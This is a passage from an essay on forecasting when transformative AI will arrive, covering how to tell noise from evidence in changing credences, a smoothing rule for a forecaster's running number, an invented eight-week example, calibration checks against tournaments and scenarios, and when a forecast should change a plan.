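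Anyone with a frequent enough record of a forecast can estimate how much of its movement is noise. Let s be the standard deviation of the change that one day's evidence justifies, and n the standard deviation of the noise in each stated number. Over k days the evidence adds up. A rational person's daily changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add, which gives ks². The noise doesn't add up, because a change compares only two answers, the first and the last, and each contributes n². So the variance of a change over k days is:

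ks² + 2n²

For a 50% credence on a question that resolves in ten years, the daily yardstick gives s = 0.83 points. Suppose n is 3 points, which is only a guess, but less than the 5 points of noise that would explain Ines's week. Variances here are in squared percentage points:

| Days between answers | Variance from evidence | Variance from noise | Noise's share | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
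| 1 | 0.7 | 18 | 96% | 4.3 points |
| 7 | 4.8 | 18 | 79% | 4.8 points |
| 30 | 20.7 | 18 | 47% | 6.2 points |
| 365 | 251 | 18 | 7% | 16.4 points |

After 26 days, evidence accounts for more of the change in a forecast than noise does. The typical weekly change is barely larger than the typical daily one, and a forecaster who sees this pattern in their own record is looking mostly at noise.

The figures assume that evidence arrives evenly. If half of it comes on a few big days, noise makes up 98% of the variance on the other days. On the day of a report that justifies a 7-point move, noise makes up only about 27%.

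Changes caused by noise also tend to reverse, so if noise makes Ines's number too high today, tomorrow's will probably be lower. With the values in the table, the correlation between one day's change and the next is −0.48, so after a rise of 4 points she should expect a fall of nearly 2 the next day. Evidence alone would give a correlation of zero. Bob's slow reporting gives a positive correlation, because each step down predicts another. Colleagues who keep reacting to each other have the same effect. A month of daily answers would be enough to detect a correlation as strong as −0.48, provided the forecaster didn't look up or remember the previous day's number.

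Reporting more often increases the movement from noise but not the expected movement from evidence. Noise adds an average of 18 squared points to each day's change, so a year of daily reports contains 6,570 squared points of it, or 0.66 on a 0-to-1 probability scale. Evidence adds about 0.025 in the same year, and a 50% credence should move by only 0.25 on average over the question's whole life. With the same noise in each report, monthly reporting would add only about 0.02 a year from noise.

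### Moods that last for weeks

The test works well only if the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the next. Some moods last for weeks, and smog during analysts' visits to Chinese companies affected forecasts they announced weeks later. If two answers share part of the same mood, that part cancels when you subtract one from the other, so the noise term becomes 2n²(1 − c), where c is the correlation between the moods on the two days.

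If the noise is still 3 points but comes from moods whose correlation over time halves every two weeks, it adds only 0.87 to the variance of a one-day change, close to the 0.69 that evidence adds. The typical daily change falls from 4.3 points to 1.2, and the correlation between one day's change and the next is about −0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. This forecaster looks steady and responsive to news, yet mood causes 56% of the variance of a daily change and 40% over 30 days.

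Over a year, this forecaster's daily reports would contain about 0.032 of movement from mood and 0.025 from evidence, so the total would be more than twice what the evidence justifies. But one year's total, like the total for any single question, would prove nothing.

Gut reactions and opinions repeated among colleagues are even harder to detect, since they may never reverse. If a forecaster jumps to 50% on seeing a model they had always expected, and stays there, their forecasts look the same as those of someone who learned something. The formula separates lasting changes from temporary ones, so it doesn't catch mistakes that last.

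### What the record of AI forecasts can show

Kokotajlo's dated forecasts are about five months apart on average. Over 150 days, independent noise of 3 points makes up only 15% of the variance of a change in a credence like the one in the table, and noise of 5 points makes up a third. The public record therefore contains very little information about daily noise. It mostly shows movement that lasted for months, whether that came from evidence, corrected models, changed definitions or other people.

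The direction of the changes offers a small clue. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date later four times and then earlier three times, so he changed direction once in six opportunities. If the changes were independent noise, they would reverse direction about two-thirds of the time, and if they reflected evidence, about half the time. The runs weakly suggest that he absorbed news gradually or shifted his views along with his colleagues. But a fair coin would switch at most once in six chances about 11% of the time, and a median date moves later anyway as time passes. He also rounded his dates, so one of the four later moves may not have been a real change.

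The revisions of November 2026 are too recent to judge. Tadepalli retreated within three weeks but gave arguments for it, so that reversal looks more like rethinking than fading excitement. If the others' forecasts also move back by the spring with no new evidence against fast progress, excitement or mutual influence will be the more likely explanation for part of the jump.

A test–retest study of a forecasting panel would measure noise most cleanly if people gave their second answer the same evening instead of a week later, because they would see hardly any new evidence in between. Researchers could repeat the study every month for a year and record each person's mood and sleep. A hundred people would be enough to estimate the variance of the same-day noise to within about 14% in a single day.

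Measuring how much of the swings evidence causes would take much longer. All hundred people read the same news, so one month of news is a single observation, however large the panel. The researchers would need many months and several milestones. To look for the effect of mood, they could use the method of deHaan and colleagues with a panel spread across many cities, since people would read the same AI report on the same morning in different weather.

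## What routine would keep an AI forecaster's numbers steady and calibrated?

Ines can't wait for somebody to run those studies, but she can organise her own estimates so that most of the noise cancels and real news still gets through. The routine proposed here has five steps, some with much better support than others:

| Step | What it guards against | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the definition | Answering a different question without noticing | Survey experiment on wording |
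| Re-estimate on a schedule, without looking at the last number | Copying old noise, and revising only when the mood strikes | Experiments on fresh second guesses; reasoning for the schedule |
| Log the evidence before choosing a number | Overreacting to weak news and counting news twice | Reasoning |
| Change the method between estimates | Repeating one method's error | Experiments with mixed results |
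| Publish a distribution | Readers mistaking a wide forecast for a date | Reasoning |

Nobody appears to have tested the whole routine on AI forecasts.

### Making the estimate

Ines first writes down the milestone, the date, whether she is allowing for a deliberate slowdown, and whether she will answer with a probability or a year. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, changing only the form of the answer doubled the forecast wait. If she later wants a better definition, she should answer the old and new questions on the same day to see how much of the change in her forecast comes from the definition.

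The forecaster makes each estimate from scratch on a fixed day and looks at her old numbers only afterwards. Experiments on second guesses support this order, since people who looked at their old answers first gained nothing overall.

The case for updating on a schedule rests on reasoning. A forecaster who revises only when something seems to have happened never records the quiet weeks, which would show how much her forecast varies without news. Schedules also slip. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly updates, but the next one appeared four and a half months later. Lifland and colleagues explained that other publications and changes to the model had delayed it. The following update came in under three months, in response to METR's report. An extra update after big news is sensible as long as the routine ones still happen.

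Before choosing a number, Ines lists what has happened since her last forecast. Each entry gives the original source and a ratio, which is how much more likely the news would be if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030 than if it doesn't. A ratio of 1.05 moves a 40% credence up by about one point, and most entries should be no stronger than that. To write the ratio, she has to judge the strength of the news as well as its direction, and people misjudged strength in the card experiments of Augenblick and colleagues.

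Naming the original source helps prevent double counting. In November 2026, Mowshowitz collected new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano and others, many of them responding to the same METR report. A reader of that round-up should log the report once and add only arguments that are new to her. Ines could also record one number based on her own reading and another that accounts for other people's views. If she shares the first with colleagues, they won't mistake their own opinions for new evidence.

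A forecaster could change her method by, for example, extrapolating a trend one week and estimating the probability of each necessary step the next. Another week, she could estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* arrive and subtract it from 100%. The evidence that changing methods helps is mixed. Researchers dispute how much people gain by arguing against their own first guess, but the AI forecasting system that Yuan and colleagues tested gained more from answering related questions than from answering the same one repeatedly.

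Alternating methods is a problem if they steadily disagree. If one always gives Ines 45% and another always gives 35%, her estimates will jump 10 points every week for no reason. Even if she averages each new estimate with her previous number, the result will swing about 1.7 points either side of 40%. If she has time, she should use both methods on the same day and average the results.

She can also ask an AI forecaster for a second opinion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium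 Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. An AI's second opinion can therefore reduce noise but is a poor check for bias.

The last step is to publish the whole distribution, or at least the dates by which the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for TED-AI peaked in 2028, with a median of 2030 and a 10% to 90% range from 2027 to some time after 2050. Readers who hear only "2030" will probably take it to mean 2029 to 2031, and may dismiss the forecaster in 2032 if TED-AI hasn't arrived.

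Gregory Lewis recommends giving a precise number and saying how easily it would change, because a vague number loses information. Ines might say, "I'm at 57% by the end of 2030, and an ordinary month's news would move that by about 7 points."

### How much should a fresh estimate count?

Ines now has a fresh estimate and a running number, which is her published forecast up to that point. She combines them with this rule:

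new running number = old running number + K × (fresh estimate − old running number)

If K is 1, she replaces the old number every time, and if K is 0, she never changes it. The best value depends on q, the variance of the change that evidence justifies between two estimates, divided by the variance of the noise in one estimate:

K = (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2

Engineers use the same rule, a simple case of the Kalman filter, to track moving objects from noisy measurements. If every variance is measured in units of the noise variance, a fresh estimate has an error variance of 1. P is the error variance of the running number just after an update. By the time of the next estimate, new evidence has moved the correct number, which raises the running number's error variance to P + q. The best average of two independent estimates weights each one in inverse proportion to its variance, so the fresh estimate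 gets weight K = (P + q)/(P + q + 1). The error variance of the combined number is the same fraction, so once P stops changing after enough updates, it equals K. Replacing P with K gives K² + qK − q = 0, and solving for K gives the formula.

Here are the results for the standard example, a 50% credence on a question that resolves in ten years, with noise of 3 points in each estimate:

| Time between estimates | Weight on the fresh estimate (K) | Noise left in the running number | Typical change in fresh estimates | Typical change in the running number |
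|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.24 | 1.5 points | 4.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 7 days | 0.51 | 2.1 points | 4.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 30 days | 0.75 | 2.6 points | 6.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 91 days | 0.89 | 2.8 points | 9.0 points | 7.9 points |

The changes in the last column are as large as the evidence justifies. With the right K, the running number moves, on average, as much as a rational forecaster's credence would.

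Weekly estimates are a better choice than daily ones for people who follow AI closely, and monthly estimates are better for everyone else. Daily estimates look best in the table only because the calculation assumes that each day's noise is independent. Someone who estimates every day will remember yesterday's number, and a bad mood can last for weeks. A weekly forecaster can average the old number and the new one, while a monthly forecaster should move three quarters of the way from the old number to the new one.

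Ines's question closes sooner than the standard one, and her noise is larger, at about 5 points. The effects of these differences on her weekly K nearly cancel, leaving it at 0.49. She could check the 5 points after a year or so by comparing how much her fresh estimates change over one week and over four. If the variances of those changes were about 61 and 96 squared points, a third of the difference between them would imply that evidence adds 11.5 squared points a week, and the noise would have a standard deviation of 5 points.

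A rough guess at the noise is good enough to start with. If Ines's noise were 3 points, her ideal K would be 0.66, but using 0.5 would raise the error in her running number only from 2.4 points to 2.6.

### Eight weeks of invented numbers

Ines begins the routine on Monday 11 January 2027. Her running number is 43.5%, the average of the 40% and 47% she gave the week before.

| Week | Log | Fresh estimate | Running number | Running number if she had smoothed week 5 |
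|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 37% | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| 2 | New coding tool, ratio 1.05 | 47% | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| 3 | Delayed data centre, ratio 0.95 | 39% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| 4 | Nothing | 48% | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| 5 | Credible report that AI research has sped up far more than she expected, ratio 2 | 62% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| 6 | Nothing | 55% | 57.0% | 54.2% |
| 7 | Nothing | 61% | 59.0% | 57.6% |
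| 8 | New test record, ratio 1.05 | 54% | 56.5% | 55.8% |

For the first four weeks she splits the difference. In week 1, for instance, halfway from 43.5% to 37% is 40.25%.

Week 5 is different because the news is large and she has already written down how strong she thinks it is. She applies that ratio directly to her running number. Her credence of 44.7% is odds of 0.81 to 1, and doubling them gives 1.61 to 1, or 61.7%. She records her fresh estimate of 62% but doesn't average it in, because averaging would wrongly halve a large, well-supported change.

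She could easily have misjudged the size of the jump, perhaps by 6 points in either direction. Her running number is therefore less reliable than usual in week 6, and the same mathematics gives the next fresh estimate a weight of 0.7. After that she goes back to weighting the running number and each fresh estimate equally. Extra weight on the next estimate also makes sense in a real case, the November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, because they published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

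Ines needs a rule for when to skip the smoothing, or she will skip it whenever she gets excited about a new number. She skips it only if she finds a definite mistake, such as an obstacle counted twice, or if a log entry she wrote before estimating has a likelihood ratio of at least 1.5 or at most two thirds. A ratio that strong is enough to move a credence near 45% by about 10 points. A fresh estimate typically differs from her running number by 7 points, and a 14-point gap should turn up by chance about one week in twenty. If she sees a gap that large and the log is empty, she should estimate again the next day before changing anything.

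She can also check whether she skips the smoothing too often. Her 17-point jump in week 5 added 292 squared points of movement, as much as 25 ordinary weeks of evidence would justify. About eight such jumps would equal all the movement she can expect before the end of 2030. If she makes more than two a year, she is probably giving surprising evidence too much weight.

Over the other seven weeks, the squared changes add up to 421 for her fresh estimates and 71 for her running number. Ordinary evidence would justify a total of 81.

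### Would smoothing hide real news?

If Ines mistakenly treated the week 5 report like any other news, her forecast would be 8 points too low that week, about 3 points too low in week 6 and about 1 point too low in week 7. A running number that moves halfway to the fresh estimate each week reflects half of a lasting change after one estimate and 94% after four. This lag matters in a fast-moving month, but it is small for a question about 2030. Publishing the fresh estimate next to the running number also shows readers a change before the running number fully reflects it.

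If Ines has set K correctly, she can't predict which way her running number will move next, because each update already includes the part of the fresh estimate that she doesn't expect to be noise. That distinguishes her smoothing from the similar behaviour of Bob, Christiano's imaginary forecaster, who knew where his number was going but lowered it gradually in public to protect his reputation. She can check K by looking at successive changes in her running number. If they tend to continue in the same direction, K is too low, and if they tend to reverse, it is too high. A year of weekly estimates would reveal only a large mistake in K, since the correlation between successive changes would have a standard error of about 0.14.

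A harder objection is that the rule makes forecasters too slow to change their minds. Atanasov and colleagues found that shrinking tournament forecasters' changes, as smoothing does, made their last forecasts worse. But those questions were short, so evidence far outweighed noise. With the figures used earlier for an 81-day question (a revision every 40 days and 8 points of noise), the formula gives K = 0.95, which is almost no smoothing. Ines's 0.5 would smooth too much on a question that closes in three months.

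The smoothing rule doesn't help a forecaster who gives new evidence too little weight when making the fresh estimate. Her numbers will look steady, so a test for excess movement won't detect the problem. Smoothing also won't correct a settled view that is 10 points too high. To find errors like these, she has to compare her forecasts with what happened.

### Checking a 2030 forecast before 2030

A forecaster can check their calibration by making forecasts that resolve soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a record of each person's accuracy, but treats extending these methods to distant questions as an open problem. The evidence so far on whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts is discouraging.

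In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about near and distant threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that people's accuracy on these had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, and none of the correlations were statistically significant. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 could easily go unnoticed, and accuracy measured on 38 questions is noisy, which would hide a real link. Those long-term views were also about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and people who agree on when transformative AI will arrive can disagree about how dangerous it will be.

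The same tournament shows why AI forecasters should score their AI questions separately. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. But on three tests of language models and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely. Both groups underestimated AI progress on these questions but overestimated progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, although the median forecast did about one standard deviation better than individuals. Ines should therefore record a plain trend line's prediction for each question and check whether her own forecasts are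 more accurate.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result from a survey limited to AI, in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference could have been chance.

The tie makes sense if the two groups disagree mostly about things the survey didn't cover. One person may have a distant date because she expects slow progress on tests, while another may expect fast progress but think that tests reveal little about useful work. Epoch AI identifies this as a central difference between Lifland and the researcher Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was almost exactly right (40% against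 an actual 40.7%), but its forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies was far too low ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). To learn about her 2030 date, Ines should pick questions that people with early and late dates answer differently. Revenue and measured speed-ups of real research are better candidates than another test score.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel shows how quickly such a check can produce a result. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Experts and superforecasters gave medians of about three and a half hours, up from one and a half when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* belongs to the same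 series of monthly surveys. The institute plans to examine what its most accurate panelists believe on other topics, but it does not appear to have published a result yet.

Nine months after first answering, 264 of the panel's experts and superforecasters again rated how important AI will be in 2040, on a scale that puts the credit card at level 7 and electricity at level 8. About 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% raised theirs by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. The average rose in both groups, as one would expect after months of fast progress. Some of the 11% may have had good reasons for moving the other way, but the rest of that movement is probably noise.

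Yearly predictions are an easier commitment. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following year's edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. Without stated probabilities, a reader can't tell whether having 48% come true is a good result. That rate would show good calibration if each prediction was meant as 50% likely, but overconfidence if each was meant as 80% likely.

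Ines should therefore attach a probability to each one. Even then, one year of results is a weak test of her calibration. If she gives 70% to each of 30 unrelated predictions, the share that come true will have a standard error of about 8 points, so she would notice if she were 20 points overconfident but not if she were 5 points off. AI questions are also rarely unrelated, because one surprisingly good model can determine the answers to several at once.

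### Keeping score against a scenario

A third check is to write a detailed scenario and measure how fast the world is moving along it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) did this for *AI 2027*. For each quantity, the group calculated a pace, where 1 means reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. It then combined the paces and adjusted its expectations for later events.

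In February 2026 the combined pace was about 65% of the scenario's, and most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation had reached $500 billion about four months late. On a standard test of fixing software bugs, the scenario predicted that AI would improve from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The scenario placed the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the original pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

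The headline figure depends heavily on how the graders combine the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the group averaged by category. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. The result also depended on which curve was used for comparison. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the scenario's pace by one curve from the group's old model, but at 0.66 times by the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

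The group raised its estimate of the pace to about 75% in July. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They calculated that at 75% the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. One descriptive prediction had clearly failed by August, because China did not appear to have merged its leading AI projects.

In November, Lifland and colleagues reckoned that METR's estimates put the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. In February, AI's speed-up of software research had been one of the measures running behind, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level. A single measure can therefore go from lagging to leading within nine months. We also can't infer whether the sudden acceleration the scenario predicts for later will come on time from a year and a half of progress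 at 75% of its pace.

Scenario tracking still has an advantage over another intuitive estimate, because most of its inputs are measurements that somebody else can check. To keep her preferences out of the result, Ines should choose the quantities and their weights when she writes the scenario, and ask someone with a different median date to grade it.

### When should a new number change a plan?

A forecaster who is also planning the next few years needs to know the credence at which a different plan would become better. Suppose Ines is choosing between two projects. One produces results after 2030 and is worth 100 if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of that year, and nothing if it has. The other produces results within months and is worth 54 either way. The long project is better if her credence that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2030 is below 46%.

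If she followed her fresh estimates, she would switch to the quick project in week 2, go back in week 3 and switch again in week 4, but if she followed her running number, she would switch only once, in week 5. The early switches would have gained her little, because near the break-even point the two projects are worth almost the same. At 47%, the long project is worth 53 and the quick one 54. If changing projects reduced the value of her work by 10, she should wait until her credence passes 56%, which didn't happen until the report in week 5.

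Many plans should stay the same after a modest change in the forecast. For example, a writer who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years might be planning a book that needs five years to have its effect. If transformative AI would make the book worthless, the book's expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be. If an exciting month raises the 20% to 27%, that falls to 73%, and the book is probably still the best option if it was clearly the best before.

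Some people argue that most timeline updates are irrelevant to decisions. One campaigner for a pause in AI development complains of people who abandon a good project that would peak in 2029, then spend months finding a faster but worse one. Such people often treat their median date for transformative AI as a deadline, as though work finished after it counted for nothing. On this view, someone whose plan changes with every new model should find a plan that depends less on timelines, and campaigning for a pause makes sense under almost any timeline.

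That argument works for people who already have a plan that suits both early and late arrival. It is weaker for those who don't, such as a government deciding whether to build up expertise over ten years or hire outside experts now. Forecasts have also persuaded people outside the field to take advanced AI seriously, and this doesn't require anyone to change plans week by week. The updates of November 2026 were large enough to matter to almost anyone with a five-year project. Someone who had thought TED-AI before 2028 unlikely, and then adopted the AI Futures Project's probability of 35% to 65%, would have good reason to reconsider a PhD that ends in 2031.

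A plan should also take into account the whole distribution, not only its middle. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next one, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Planning only for the next term, the most likely of the four, would mean ignoring nearly two thirds of the possibilities. Many people who work on AI risk give extra weight to early arrival, because the world would be less prepared and each hour of work might count for more. That is a sensible way to divide effort, but the extra weight belongs in the plan, because a forecaster who raises the probability for that reason can no longer score it.

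The date when a decision becomes hard to reverse also matters. After a surprise like the one in week 5, Ines can take small steps at once, such as looking for quicker projects or postponing a commitment that starts in the autumn. Before a major step that she can't undo, she loses little by waiting for two or three more fresh estimates, unless the opportunity will be gone by then.
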